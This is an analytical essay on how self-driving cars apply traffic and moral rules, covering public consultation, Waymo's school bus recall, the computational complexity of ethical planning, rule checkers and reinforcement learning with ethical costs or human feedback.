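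Reed and colleagues draw on a consultation by the Law Commission of England and Wales, which received 178 responses. Some respondents would let a car exceed the speed limit for five or ten seconds at most, for instance to finish overtaking before an oncoming vehicle arrives. Others replied that a car that needs to speed should not have begun the manoeuvre, and that any tolerance would become the new speed limit. A majority accepted mounting the pavement as a last resort to avoid a collision, a small majority accepted it at low speed to let an emergency vehicle pass, and about a third accepted it to keep traffic moving. A minority would never allow it, because children, old people and people with disabilities may be unable to get out of the way.

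Because people disagreed about even these two rules, Reed and colleagues conclude that no list of exceptions could cover every situation. They want governments to consult the public and then define an "ethical goal function", a formula that scores a car's possible actions. Officials could update it as evidence comes in. The car would speed or mount the pavement whenever doing so scored best. They say the function need not be purely utilitarian, since it could also take into account who acts and how.

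One objection to this is that nobody has written such a function, as Reed and colleagues acknowledge. People who disagree about whether a car may mount the pavement will probably also disagree about the weights that decide when it does. And if the car obeys the law only when obedience scores best, it will break any traffic rule whenever breaking it scores better. Reed and colleagues report that an entire conference audience agreed in a poll that safety should come before comfort and travel time, but a car that applied this ranking strictly would wait behind the van forever.

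Predictability also matters, because other people rely on cars to stop at red lights and stay off the pavement. Reed and colleagues cite Goodall's finding that automated vehicles were 4.8 times as likely as human-driven ones to be struck from behind. Goodall suggested that where and when the automated vehicles stopped at junctions probably contributed. If they surprised other drivers by being more cautious than human drivers, the finding supports some flexibility about rules at least as much as it supports strict obedience.

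I think the most serious problem is false alarms, which Reed and colleagues touch on only when they note that the car must determine whether it faces an emergency. Suppose a car meets a real emergency that justifies mounting the pavement once in ten million kilometres, and its software wrongly detects one once in a million kilometres. The car will be mistaken ten of every eleven times it mounts the pavement. It therefore has to detect emergencies more accurately the more rarely they justify breaking a rule.

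### Conflicts and failures on the road

Driverless taxis have already acted on false alarms of this sort. In late 2025, cars operated by Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, stopped for school buses with flashing red lights, then drove on while the lights were still flashing. Waymo explained the cause in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the American vehicle safety regulator. The software had one rule to stay stopped for a school bus and another not to impede priority vehicles, which include school buses. When it calculated that the car might be in the way of the bus or another priority vehicle, the second rule took precedence and the car moved off.

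A change in prediction exposed this rule conflict. The rule about priority vehicles had been in the software for some time without causing this behaviour. In August 2025, Waymo released an update that changed how the software predicts other road users' intentions, and the software began to classify the cars as impeding vehicles at school bus stops. This would have done no harm if the rules had been ranked correctly. Waymo fixed the fault by stopping the rule about impeding vehicles from overriding the duty to stay stopped. The recall covered 3,067 vehicles, and Waymo knew of 12 citations and no collisions related to the fault.

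The new ranking didn't end the violations. On 12 January 2026 in Austin, Texas, a Waymo car stopped for a school bus that was picking up children. According to the National Transportation Safety Board's preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the car asked a remote worker whether this was a school bus with active signals. The worker answered "No," and the car drove past the extended stop arms. The car had failed to identify the bus and its signals by itself, and the worker's answer was wrong, but nothing in the account suggests that two rules conflicted.

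The two failures would have looked the same to a bystander, because in both the car stopped and then drove on too early. Engineers need the car's records to tell whether to change a ranking, a detector or the instructions to remote staff. In November 2026, NHTSA began examining whether Waymo's remedy was adequate, because most of the incidents had happened after Waymo said the remedy was complete (Claims Journal, *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations*, 2026).

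A power cut in San Francisco in December 2025 exposed a conflict between caution and keeping traffic moving. Waymo's cars treat a traffic light without power as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask a remote worker for confirmation before they proceed. Waymo says in *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day, but a spike in requests left some cars waiting for answers and adding to the congestion. The cars had recognised the dark signals, so the problem was mainly how much priority to give caution over traffic flow. Waymo had set up the confirmation checks when its fleet was smaller, and it responded by giving the cars information about power cuts so that they could proceed more decisively.

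Self-driving cars commonly default to stopping when in doubt, according to the safety researcher Philip Koopman, quoted in Fortune (2025). In the van example, this default ranks the rule against obstructing traffic last. One waiting car delays other people slightly, but dozens waiting at once can block an ambulance, so that breaking the lowest-ranked rule endangers someone's life. A planner that ranks the rules for each car separately doesn't account for this combined effect.

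Emergency scenes are harder to classify. In a July 2026 letter to developers, NHTSA (2026) described driverless cars that had driven into active emergency scenes, blocked ambulances and firefighters, or failed to recognise and respond to flares, smoke and traffic cones. Failing to recognise a flare is a perception problem, but a car that blocks an ambulance may have failed to detect it or may have stayed put because moving would have meant crossing a line or mounting the kerb. The letter gives too little detail about individual incidents to separate these causes. NHTSA does call the inability to detect and respond to such scenes a "functional insufficiency", and it rejects the idea that these scenes are rare edge cases.

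In *Robotaxis Need Clear Rules*, Tsipursky (2026) proposes that manufacturers identify in advance where ordinary driving rules may conflict with emergency directions, such as when a police officer waves cars through a red light, and show regulators what the car will do. The school bus recall suggests that one demonstration would not be enough. Waymo's faulty ranking caused no known school bus violations until Waymo updated another part of the software, so manufacturers would have to repeat the demonstration whenever they change how a car perceives or predicts, even if its rules stay the same.

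## Fitting the calculation into the time available

A planner has to apply its rules before the situation on the road changes. Geisslinger and colleagues' planner calculates a new trajectory every tenth of a second, and a car at 50 km/h travels 1.4 metres in that time. If finding the best trajectory takes longer than the time available, the car has to use a worse one, whatever moral principle its makers chose.

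In *On the Computational Complexity of Ethics*, Stenseke (2023) examines which moral problems a computer can solve with a realistic amount of time and memory, and concludes that "perfect moral machines are impossible." Utilitarian rules seem especially likely to exceed these limits, because they require the machine to predict and compare outcomes.

### How computing time grows

Stenseke starts with an easy case in which the car can use an oracle, an imaginary device that answers any question in one step. The car queries the oracle for how good the outcome of each of its $n$ possible actions would be, then selects the action with the best outcome, so doubling the number of actions doubles the time required.

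The calculation gets harder when the car can combine actions such as braking, steering left, sounding its horn and flashing its lights. The value of a combination may not equal the sum of its parts, since braking and steering may each be safe while doing both makes the car skid. The car therefore has to evaluate every combination, and for $n$ actions there are $2^n - 1$. There are far more if order matters, as when braking before steering has a different result from steering before braking.

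| Available actions | Combinations | Ordered plans |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 15 | 64 |
| 10 | 1,023 | 9,864,100 |
| 20 | 1,048,575 | about $6.6 \times 10^{18}$ |

Faster hardware barely helps. If a computer can handle 20 actions in a given time, one 1,000 times as fast could handle about 30 in the same time, or about 22 if the order of the actions matters.

Computer scientists usually call a problem tractable if some method solves it in a time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size, such as $n^2$ or $n^3$. P is the class of yes-or-no problems with such a method. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution that quickly, even if finding one takes much longer. A completed Sudoku, for example, is easy to check. A problem is NP-hard if a fast method for solving it would also give a fast method for every problem in NP. NP-hard problems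 therefore have no fast general method unless P equals NP.

Nobody has proved that P and NP differ. *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets* (Basu and Sabin, 2026) reports that most computer scientists believe they do, and that even a proof that they are equal might not provide a method fast enough to use. *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen* (Aaronson, 2026) describes two proofs that VP ≠ VNP, which the AI companies Anthropic and OpenAI released on the same day in November 2026. VP ≠ VNP is an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP, and proving it does not settle whether P and NP differ.

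Stenseke assumes that P and NP differ, which seems safe for anyone designing a car today. Some of the problems he discusses are also hard for PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. These problems would probably remain intractable even if P equalled NP. The argument from the number of combinations doesn't depend on any such assumption. If any combination might turn out unexpectedly well or badly, the car must evaluate all of them to be sure of finding the best.

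### Predicting without an oracle

A real car has to estimate outcomes. One common tool is a Bayesian network, a diagram of uncertain facts with arrows from causes to effects. Each fact has a probability that depends on its causes. For example, rain weakens a cyclist's brakes and worsens a driver's view, and both affect the chance of a collision. Stenseke's network for the trolley problem has eight yes-or-no facts, including whether it is a public holiday, whether the operators are stressed and whether someone pulls the lever.

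Eight such facts have only 256 combinations, but 30 have more than a billion. The shape of the network determines how many of these the computer must work through. If the facts form a chain in which each depends only on the one before, the computer can go along the chain and drop each fact after using it. This takes about $nv^2$ steps for $n$ facts with $v$ possible values each, or about 120 steps for 30 yes-or-no facts.

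No such shortcut works in general when many facts depend on many others. Stenseke reports that, for arbitrary Bayesian networks, both exact inference and approximation with a guaranteed limit on the error are NP-hard. One method gives guaranteed approximations in reasonable time, but only if the network contains no extreme probabilities, such as values near zero. Driving involves many such probabilities, because the events a planner most needs to account for, such as a cyclist's sudden swerve, are rare.

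### Counting three seconds of driving

Suppose a car plans three seconds ahead in half-second steps. At each step it can hold its course, accelerate, brake, move left or move right. Five manoeuvres over six steps give

$$5^6 = 15{,}625$$

plans. Ten other road users are nearby, and each may continue, slow down or turn, which gives

$$3^{10} = 59{,}049$$

possible situations. Testing every plan in every situation takes about 923 million evaluations. At one microsecond each, that is about 15 minutes.

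To finish within 100 milliseconds, the car would need to perform more than nine billion evaluations a second. A powerful parallel processor might get close, but each extra step multiplies the number of evaluations by five, and each extra road user multiplies it by three. Planning five seconds ahead with 20 road users would take the same processor about six weeks.

Current planners avoid this count by considering far fewer possibilities. *Vec-QMDP* (2026), a planner designed for real-time driving, uses three possible paths, such as following the lane or changing to the next one. Each path can stay as it is or shift a metre to the left or right, which gives the car nine options. An eight-second plan contains four two-second steps, so there are $9^4 = 6{,}561$ possible sequences. Choosing from five manoeuvres every half second would give about 153 billion over the same eight seconds. The planner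 also samples from the predicted movements of other road users instead of working through every combination.

A cycle of 100 milliseconds is typical, but it isn't a fixed standard. *Think Fast* (2025), a paper about robots that intercept flying objects, mentions an earlier driving planner by Bai and colleagues that accounted for pedestrians' intentions and ran at 3 Hz. A car at 50 km/h travels 4.6 metres in the third of a second between plans.

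### Plans that depend on what the car sees

In the count above, a plan was a fixed list of manoeuvres. A sensible driver's plan is conditional, such as "brake if she steps out, and drive on if she waits." The standard model for such planning is the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, which Roff expects self-driving cars to use more and more. It consists of:

- the possible states of the world and the actions available
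- the probability that each action leads from one state to another
- a reward or cost for each result
- the possible observations, and how likely each one is in each state.

The car never knows the state for certain. Instead, it keeps a belief $b$, which assigns a probability to each possible state and, as Roff explains, sums up the past so that the car does not have to store every observation. After action $a$ and observation $o$, the new belief in state $s'$ is

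$$b'(s') \propto O(o \mid s', a) \sum_s P(s' \mid s, a)\, b(s)$$

The sum predicts the new state of the world, and $O$ adjusts this prediction for what the car observed. The symbol $\propto$ means that the results must still be scaled to add up to 1.

Suppose the car estimates a 20% chance that a pedestrian at the kerb intends to cross. People who intend to cross look toward the car 60% of the time, and others 10% of the time. The probability that she intends to cross and looks is 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12, and the probability that she doesn't intend to cross but looks anyway is 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08. If she looks, the car's estimate that she intends to cross therefore rises to 0.12/(0.12 + 0.08), or 60%.

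A POMDP also accounts for what the car could learn. In an invented example, there is a 1% chance that a child is standing behind a parked van, and the penalties are 1,000 for hitting the child, 20 for stopping for the child, and 2 for slowing down to look. If the car keeps its speed, it will pass the van before it can see whether a child is there, so the expected penalty is 0.01 × 1,000 = 10. If it slows down, the expected penalty is 2 + 0.01 × 20 = 2.2. The car therefore slows down, without needing a separate rule about parked vans.

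This ability takes a lot of computation. If the car could make just two different observations after each manoeuvre, a six-step plan would need up to 63 choices, one for each history of observations. There are about $10^{44}$ such plans. A planner can work backward from the last step and examine only about a million branches, but real sensors give far more than two possible readings. Stenseke reports that finding the best policy is PSPACE-complete for POMDPs with a limited number of steps, which makes it one of the hardest problems in PSPACE. With no limit on the number of steps, the problem is undecidable, meaning that no program can solve every case.

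Even deciding what to watch can be intractable. Stenseke compares the problem to a kindergarten with more children than babysitters, where any unwatched child may get into mischief. Similarly, a car that can predict only 10 of 30 road users in detail has to choose which 10. For the general version, known as the restless bandit problem, no fast method can guarantee even an approximately optimal answer.

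### Rules take computing time too

Many writers on machine ethics assume that duties take less computation than outcomes. This is true in the simplest case, where the car has a stored response to every situation, such as stopping at a red light. The car then only has to look the response up, however difficult the moral reasoning behind it was.

But a complete table would be far too large. If each of ten road users can have three intentions, 20 distances and ten speeds, the table needs $600^{10}$, or about $6 \times 10^{27}$, entries. Engineers have to group situations, and someone must make sure that the stored response is right for every situation in a group. The car must also recognise which group its current situation belongs to.

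Lindner, Mattmüller and Nebel (2019), in *Moral Permissibility of Action Plans*, compare how much computation different moral principles require. They describe the world as a list of facts, such as whether a person is alive, and give a moral value to each fact and each action. They then work out how hard it is to check whether a finished plan is permissible under each principle.

| Principle | A plan is permissible if | Difficulty of checking |
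|---|---|---|
| Deontology | none of its actions is bad in itself | proportional to the plan's length |
| Do no harm | skipping some of its actions would not have avoided any of the final harm | co-NP-complete |
| No harm as a means | none of the final harm helped to achieve the goal | co-NP-complete |
| Double effect | it has no bad actions, a good goal, no harm as a means, and more good than bad in the result | co-NP-complete |
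| Asimov's first law | no other plan would have prevented any of the final harm | PSPACE-complete |
| Utilitarianism | no other plan leads to a better final state | PSPACE-complete |

"Co-NP-complete" means that a violation is easy to confirm once someone points it out, but ruling out every violation may take exponential time. Under "do no harm," the computer may have to check what would happen if the car skipped each possible set of actions. A plan with 20 actions has more than a million such sets.

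Skipping one action at a time can miss harm that the car caused, so the computer also has to skip actions together. Suppose a car blasts its horn beside a cyclist and passes her very closely, and either action alone would have made her fall. If the computer skips only one, she still falls because of the other, and the car looks harmless. If it skips both, she doesn't fall, which shows that the car caused the harm.

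Duty-based principles are therefore not always easier to compute than outcome-based ones. Many philosophers would class the ban on using harm as a means as a duty, and checking it is intractable in general. Plain deontology takes little computation only because someone labelled the actions beforehand. In their models of the two trolley cases, Lindner and colleagues gave pushing a man off a bridge a value of −1 and pulling a lever a value of 0. A car's basic actions are steering, accelerating and braking, none of which is bad in itself. To find out whether steering left would break a duty not to hit anyone, the car needs much the same prediction as a utilitarian planner.

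Duties written in logic can require a little computation or a lot, depending on what the computer has to do with them. Checking a two-second trajectory against the safe-distance rule takes only about 200 comparisons if the trajectory is divided into tenths of a second and ten other vehicles are nearby. Establishing whether a statement follows from general principles in every possible situation is much harder. Stenseke reports that this problem is PSPACE-complete for several standard logics of necessity and possibility.

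Deontic logics, which add obligation and permission to ordinary logic, vary widely in how hard they are to compute with. One that represents which agent brings about which result is undecidable. Another, which derives obligations from facts, is at least as hard as the hardest problems in NP. Governatori and colleagues built a tractable one, but it can express only simple statements, such as that a particular thing is obligatory or permitted. Engineers who want more complex duties can still search for contradictions overnight, so that the car only has to check trajectories while driving.

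Moral terms cause a different difficulty because people disagree about when they apply. The word "reckless", for example, both describes how someone drives and condemns it. Stenseke considers a sceptical argument that moral language is undecidable as long as such disagreements last. This argument seems to confuse disagreement with undecidability. A problem is undecidable if it has definite answers but no program can always find them, while people who dispute a word haven't agreed on what the answer is. Once a manufacturer defines reckless driving by speed and distance, the car can apply the definition in microseconds, but more computing power would not resolve disagreement about the definition itself.

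Shared rules can also save computing time. What one driver should do often depends on what the others will do, which depends on what they expect of him. A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices that no driver would want to change alone, and computer scientists believe that finding one is intractable in general, even for two players. A public signal makes coordination easier. In Stenseke's example, traffic lights direct one driver to wait and the other to go, and neither gains by disobeying. This is a correlated equilibrium, which a computer can find in polynomial time, though finding the one with the highest total benefit is often NP-hard. A car that stops at red does not have to calculate what each driver expects of every other, so utilitarians have as much reason as deontologists to welcome such rules.

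### Do these results rule out utilitarian cars?

Stenseke suggests that utilitarianism and related theories may work better as ideals than as methods for making decisions. The complexity results support this if it means that a car cannot guarantee the best outcome in every possible situation, but they do not rule out useful comparisons of expected harms.

NP-hardness describes how worst-case computing time grows as a problem gets larger. It does not give the running time for a car with ten road users around it. Stenseke likewise notes that small problems can be easy and that many NP-hard problems become manageable if some part of them stays small. He adds that a complexity analysis reveals little about a self-driving car's moral competence unless the analysis starts from that particular car's capacities.

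Limiting how far ahead the car plans also changes how the principles compare in computational difficulty. Lindner and colleagues' utilitarian check is PSPACE-complete because reaching a better final state might take an extremely long plan. If the rule considers only plans up to a modest length, anyone can refute a plan by producing a better one, which a computer can verify quickly. The utilitarian check is then in co-NP, as is the check for "do no harm."

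The sum of risks has a structure that makes it much cheaper still. The count of 923 million evaluations treated all ten road users together. But if each person's risk depends only on that person's movements and the car's, the planner can calculate the ten risks separately and add them:

$$15{,}625 \times 10 \times 3 = 468{,}750$$

At one microsecond each, this takes about half a second on one processor, and several processors working in parallel could finish within 100 milliseconds. The total is exactly what the planner would get by working through all 59,049 situations, because the expected value of a sum equals the sum of the expected values, even when people's movements are correlated.

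The method fails when road users affect one another. If the car brakes and the driver behind swerves into a cyclist, the cyclist's risk depends on that driver as well. A planner that adds up separate risks cannot represent this crash. Engineers could include a few important interactions, such as those between the cyclist and the two nearest vehicles, but then the number of situations rises again.

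A utilitarian also has to count the time spent calculating, because a longer search for the best option can cause more harm than it prevents. Suppose a car travelling at 50 km/h would stop just short of a pedestrian if it braked immediately at 8 m/s². If it spends another 0.2 seconds looking for a better option before braking, it hits her at about 24 km/h.

This fits the old distinction between a criterion of rightness and a decision procedure. Engineers can compare several fast planners by the harm they cause over millions of simulated trips, and install the least harmful one. The comparison can take months of computing, because no one's safety depends on a quick answer. The engineers have then followed a utilitarian principle in choosing the software, even if the car does not always find the best trajectory.

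### What the shortcuts cost

Sampling, simplifying and computing in advance allow the car to act in time, but it then applies its rule only to the trajectories it sampled and the outcomes it modelled.

Suppose a planner, like *Vec-QMDP*, can shift its path only by a whole metre. Its usual path would pass a cyclist at 0.9 metres. Shifting one metre to the left would leave a gap of 1.9 metres, but an oncoming lorry leaves room for only 1.6, and shifting one metre to the right would hit the cyclist. The car could safely leave 1.5 metres, but the planner doesn't have that option. A planner with a strict 1.5-metre rule waits behind the cyclist, while one that weighs risk against delay may pass at 0.9 metres. Both choose correctly from the options they have. Engineers could build a later stage of the software to adjust the path and find the better gap. Otherwise, every car with this software will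 make the same choice in the same situation.

A planner that samples only some of the possible trajectories can still check whether its chosen one keeps 1.5 metres from the cyclist. If it finds none that complies, it may wait unnecessarily, but it will not break the rule by mistake unless its predictions are wrong. It cannot check whether a trajectory causes the least harm, because that requires comparing it with every alternative. Engineers therefore have a practical reason to write the most important protections as constraints, like the 1.5-metre rule, even if their aim is to reduce total harm.

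The planner also samples what other people might do. Suppose there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that a cyclist will swerve, and the planner draws 50 possible futures. About 95% of the time, none of them includes the swerve, so the planner treats that risk as zero. When one does, the planner estimates the risk at 20 times its true value, and the car may brake sharply for no visible reason. These errors cancel out on average over many sets of samples, but the car acts on one set at a time.

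Engineers can reduce this problem by drawing dangerous futures more often and giving each one less weight. They then have to choose which dangers to include. If they draw extra cases of cars braking suddenly but none of cyclists swerving, the planner will estimate drivers' risks more reliably than cyclists', even though its cost function weighs everyone equally.

Simplifying the model can make the car less cautious. *Vec-QMDP* builds on an approximation called QMDP, which treats all uncertainty as if it will disappear after the next action. In the example of the parked van, a QMDP planner calculates as if the car will soon detect whether a child is there, even if it keeps its speed. The expected penalty comes out as 0.2 for driving on, because the calculation includes time to stop, and 2.2 for slowing down. The car therefore drives on, although the true expected penalty for doing so is 10.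 Engineers would have to add a separate rule about slowing beside parked vans to restore the caution that the full calculation provides. *Vec-QMDP* models uncertainty about what other road users intend, so its calculation would leave out a hidden child unless the engineers added possible pedestrians behind obstacles.

Some approximate methods guarantee a result within a fixed distance of the best one, but the guarantee may be morally weak. Suppose a method guarantees no more than twice the least possible harm. If the best policy for a fleet would cause 30 deaths a year, a policy that causes 60 would still meet the guarantee. Stenseke points out that someone would have to justify how far from the best is acceptable, on grounds other than mathematics.

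Shortcuts also make it harder to assign blame after a crash. Stenseke notes that when a moral theory requires unrealistic computations, it can be unclear whether a harmful act was wrong or merely incompetent. For a car, investigators can partly separate the two by rerunning the planner on the recorded situation for hours, with thousands of times as many trajectories and futures. If the longer run finds a much safer path, the fault lies in the search rather than in the moral rule. But a longer run will not reveal harms that the model cannot represent, such as a driver swerving into a cyclist, because the planner counts them as zero.

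## Combining fixed rules with learned behaviour

Fixed rules leave gaps where engineers can't state a duty exactly or foresee a conflict. Learned software can fill some of these gaps by copying how careful drivers behave in situations nobody described in advance, but it doesn't guarantee that the car will leave 1.5 metres when passing a cyclist.

In an interview in the Austrian Ministry of Defence's *Ethical and Legal Aspects of Unmanned Systems* (2010), the philosopher Colin Allen recalls starting from the technical question of whether a machine could compute theories such as Kant's or Bentham's. He and Wendell Wallach later called this the top-down approach. According to a Yale Scientific article on Wallach's work, designers can program behaviour directly while a robot is limited enough for them to foresee every situation. They cannot foresee every situation a car will meet on a public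 road.

In *Artificial morality*, Allen, Smit and Wallach noted that different strategies also need different criteria for success. For example, a top-down car succeeds if it follows its principle, and a bottom-up car succeeds if people find its driving acceptable. *Merging Top-Down and Bottom-Up* (2009), a chapter of Allen and Wallach's book *Moral Machines*, returns to Aristotle's virtues because general theories are hard to apply. A virtue is a hybrid because people can describe it explicitly but acquire it through practice. An engineer might describe patience behind a cyclist in a few sentences, then train the car on recordings of patient drivers. Most hybrids for cars are less ambitious, using written rules for some parts of the software and learning for others.

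### Are written rules easier to predict and explain?

*A qualified defense of top-down approaches in machine ethics* favours written principles because people can predict what the machine will do and find out how it reached a decision. The article recommends such principles mainly where the ethical answers are fairly uncontroversial. In *Mental Time-Travel, Semantic Flexibility, and A.I. Ethics*, Arvan argues more pessimistically that existing ways of programming ethics make requirements too strict, too flexible or too unpredictable. For example, "never cross a solid line" is too strict for a car behind a broken-down van, while "cross when reasonable" allows almost anything. A car that learns the meaning of "reasonable" from examples may behave unpredictably.

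How predictable a written rule makes a car depends on what someone wants to predict. The programmers of the chess computer Deep Blue could not foresee its moves, but they knew it would try to win. Similarly, a harm-minimising planner always chooses the option with the lower total harm, but in the earlier overtaking example a tiny change in one probability reversed its choice, which nobody beside the road could have predicted. A constraint such as the 1.5-metre gap makes the car's behaviour much easier to predict, provided the car measures the gap correctly and has a trajectory that complies.

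Even explicit rules can produce new behaviour when the software around them changes, as happened before Waymo's school bus recall.

The case for explainability is stronger, though it covers only part of the system. After a crash, an investigator can read in the planner's log that passing close scored slightly lower than moving over, which explains the choice. The log doesn't show why a neural network estimated a 0.002 chance of hitting the cyclist. With a fully learned driver, the investigator has no such comparison to read and has to experiment, such as by moving the cyclist half a metre in simulation and running the software again.

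Written rules are also easier to repair. Waymo could stop one rule from overriding another, but engineers who find the same fault in a fully learned driver have to retrain it and then check that it hasn't become worse at something else.

### Three designs

Engineers can put fixed limits around a cost function, as Geisslinger and colleagues did, though learned software may still supply the predictions. They can also let a trained driving model propose plans and have separate software check them against rules. Or they can build the ethics into the model's training, through rewards or human feedback, and let it act without a check.

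| Design | What it can guarantee | How it fails | How the failure shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed limits with a cost function inside them | The car meets the limits, by its own estimates, if any sampled trajectory does | Wrong estimates, missing rules, or no trajectory that complies | In the log, as a recorded violation or an estimate that turns out wrong |
| Learned driver with a rule checker | The car doesn't follow a plan that the checker recognises as breaking a rule | A bad plan breaks no rule, or the checker makes a mistake | Rejected plans are easy to count, but bad plans that pass leave no trace |
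| Driver trained on ethical rewards or feedback | Nothing in a single case, only average results in tests | The driver learns something other than what its makers intended | Often only in statistics from many trips |

When no trajectory complies with the rules, the first design needs a fallback, such as Geisslinger's validity levels or a rulebook. A checker also needs a fallback, usually braking, because rejecting a plan doesn't produce a better one.

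Checkers don't determine how the car divides risk. In the earlier lane example, both positions were legal and neither led to an imminent collision, so a checker would approve either one, even though more cyclists die under the second. A checker that considers only the objects it has detected may also miss a lack of caution. In *Is a Robotaxi Crash Really "Unavoidable"?*, Koopman objects that some crash models have the same gap, because they test only how a car reacts once a child comes into view and ignore whether it should already have been more careful.

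The safety a checker adds depends heavily on whether it makes different mistakes from the driver. Suppose the driver misses one pedestrian in 10,000 and the checker misses one in 1,000. If their errors are independent, both miss one in 10 million. If half of the driver's misses have a cause that also makes the checker fail, such as glare on a shared camera, both miss about one in 20,000, or 500 times as many.

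False rejections also matter. A car that makes ten plans a second makes 36,000 an hour, so a checker that wrongly rejects one plan in a million will do so about once every 28 hours of driving, and the car may brake suddenly each time.

NVIDIA's *An Introduction to the Safety Force Field* describes a checker that engineers can add to any driving software. NVIDIA was able to prove the checker's guarantees mathematically because it separated obstacle avoidance, which depends on geometry and braking distances, from traffic rules. The proof therefore doesn't cover rules such as stopping for a school bus.

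### What the robotaxi companies describe

Waymo's published design is closest to a learned driver with a checker. According to Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025), a generative machine-learning model produces the trajectories and a separate onboard layer verifies them. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) adds that this layer checks every proposed trajectory against physical limits and traffic laws, and acts as a "hard backstop."

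Waymo calls the checker AI-based and says it uses techniques such as reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error. The limits may be fixed while the software that checks whether a plan breaks them is partly learned. Waymo doesn't publish the limits or their order of priority.

Waymo also trains its driver with rewards, adding or deducting points for its actions in simulation. A second system, the Critic, looks for undesirable driving, including unsafe or illegal actions, rough turns and uncomfortable braking. Waymo warns that without a good Critic, the driver risks "grading its own homework." But the driver, the simulator and the Critic all derive from the same underlying model, so a blind spot in that model could affect all three.

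Zoox (2026), Amazon's robotaxi company, describes a more independent collision checker. It uses its own perception and algorithms to determine whether the main system's trajectory is safe or whether to intervene, so the two systems are less likely to make the same error. Zoox may also use harm in training, because a patent listed by Justia describes a reward based on how severe an impact would be, given its speed, angle and area. Geisslinger and colleagues' harm formula uses similar quantities. The patent doesn't show that Zoox uses the method, though.

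These are the companies' own accounts. Axios' *How Zoox decided its robotaxi was safe* (2026) cautions that Zoox's framework reflects the company's own assumptions and is not an independent certification. The Next Web's *Zoox has shown its safety workings* (2026) notes that Zoox published the framework three weeks after recalling its whole fleet.

Tesla relies more heavily on learning. *A Peek into Tesla's Autonomous Future* (2025) introduces a talk by Tesla's head of AI, Ashok Elluswamy, on the "end-to-end" system behind the company's driver assistance and robotaxis, in which one neural network turns sensor data directly into driving commands. In Teslarati's *Tesla VP explains why end-to-end AI is the future of self-driving*, Elluswamy says cars constantly face "mini-trolley problems," such as whether to enter an empty oncoming lane to avoid a puddle. He says training on human data gives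 the cars values "aligned with what humans value."

Waymo disagrees. Its vice president Srikanth Thirumalai said in Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) that pure end-to-end systems did not meet the company's safety bar at the scale at which it operates. Neither the interview nor Waymo's post gives figures to support this, and Axios points out that the standards Waymo wants the industry to adopt favour Waymo because of its head start.

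### Training on an ethical cost

Li and Okhrin tested how far training alone can reduce risk to other people. Their software learns to choose a target speed, a position in the lane and how far ahead to plan, and conventional software then steers the car along a smooth path. During training, it earns rewards for progress and pays a separate cost for risk. If $J(\pi)$ is the expected reward of a driving policy $\pi$ and $D(\pi)$ its expected total cost, the software looks for

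$$\max_{\pi} J(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad D(\pi) \le \eta$$

The cost uses the same average-risk, equality and worst-off terms as Geisslinger and colleagues' planner. The limit $\eta$ applies to the average cost, so it does not protect any particular person. With a limit of 0.6, a policy complies if nine trips in ten have zero cost and the tenth has a cost of 5, because the average is 0.5.

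Li and Okhrin trained the software on 1,300 scenarios from recorded American traffic and tested it on another 75. The table gives average risk scores for the strictest limit, 0.6. The standard version had no risk cost.

| Training | Risk to others | Risk to the car |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.398 | 0.082 |
| Counts only the car's risk | 0.099 | 0.041 |
| Counts everyone's risk | 0.071 | 0.029 |

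The largest improvement came from counting risk at all, even if only the risk to the car. Counting the risk to other people as well lowered their risk further and seemed to make the car safer too. At the loosest limit, however, the risk to the car was lower when only that risk was counted (0.025 compared with 0.031), so the benefit to the car is uncertain.

Risk to others was 0.071 in the full version, which set a limit on the ethical cost. It was 0.158 when the researchers instead subtracted the same cost from the reward and used an otherwise simpler training method. The software had trouble learning from dangerous moments because they were so rare in the recordings, so the full version replayed informative experiences more often. Without this replay, risk to others rose to 0.165.

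In one test, the car followed a cyclist on a narrow road with heavy oncoming traffic. The standard version tried to overtake with very little room. The ethical version stayed behind, although nobody had given it a rule about overtaking cyclists.

The scores are calculated with the same risk formula that the software was trained to minimise, and they are too high to be realistic injury rates. The software also received accurate positions for everyone nearby, which a real car would not have.

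Setting the rewards also involves moral choices. Reaching the destination adds 25 points, hitting a vehicle subtracts 10, and hitting a pedestrian or cyclist subtracts 15, the same as driving off the road. Suppose one plan will either reach the destination or hit a pedestrian, and another will do neither. Counting only these points, the first plan has the higher expected score if the chance of hitting the pedestrian is below 62.5%. Li and Okhrin rely on the cost limit to rule out such plans, but the standard version had no limit.

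### The Ethical Decision Head

People can also supply the reward by judging what the car does. Mbrice, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *The Ethical Decision Head*, trained software to take over when braking can no longer prevent a collision. The software can make the car hold its course, swerve left or swerve right. They wrote 200 scenarios and used 160 for training and 40 for testing. Each scenario is a list of 40 numbers, including how many pedestrians the car would hit under each action.

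Each scenario had a correct answer under each of two rules. The utilitarian answer is the action that hits the fewest pedestrians. The Kantian answer is always "maintain course," so software could get every case right while ignoring the scenario. The Kantian version learned to give that answer, which the researchers treat only as a check that training worked. The result shows little about Kant's ethics, because a car following this rule runs over a pedestrian even when the next lane is empty.

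Two raters then compared pairs of trajectories and chose the more ethical one. Both came from a college population and had never studied either theory. A reward model learned to predict their choices with the formula

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(R_A - R_B)}}$$

where $R_A$ and $R_B$ are the rewards it assigns to the two trajectories. Equal rewards give a 50% chance, and a reward 2 points higher gives 88%. The learned reward made up 70% of the training signal, and basic safety constraints made up the rest.

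After this training, the utilitarian version chose the utilitarian answer in only 17 of the 40 test cases (42.5%). Without human feedback, its accuracy peaked at 90.3%. Mbrice and colleagues report that in about half of the scenarios it chose self-sacrifice, which the raters had rewarded, over minimising casualties. They conclude that it learned ethics as people practise it.

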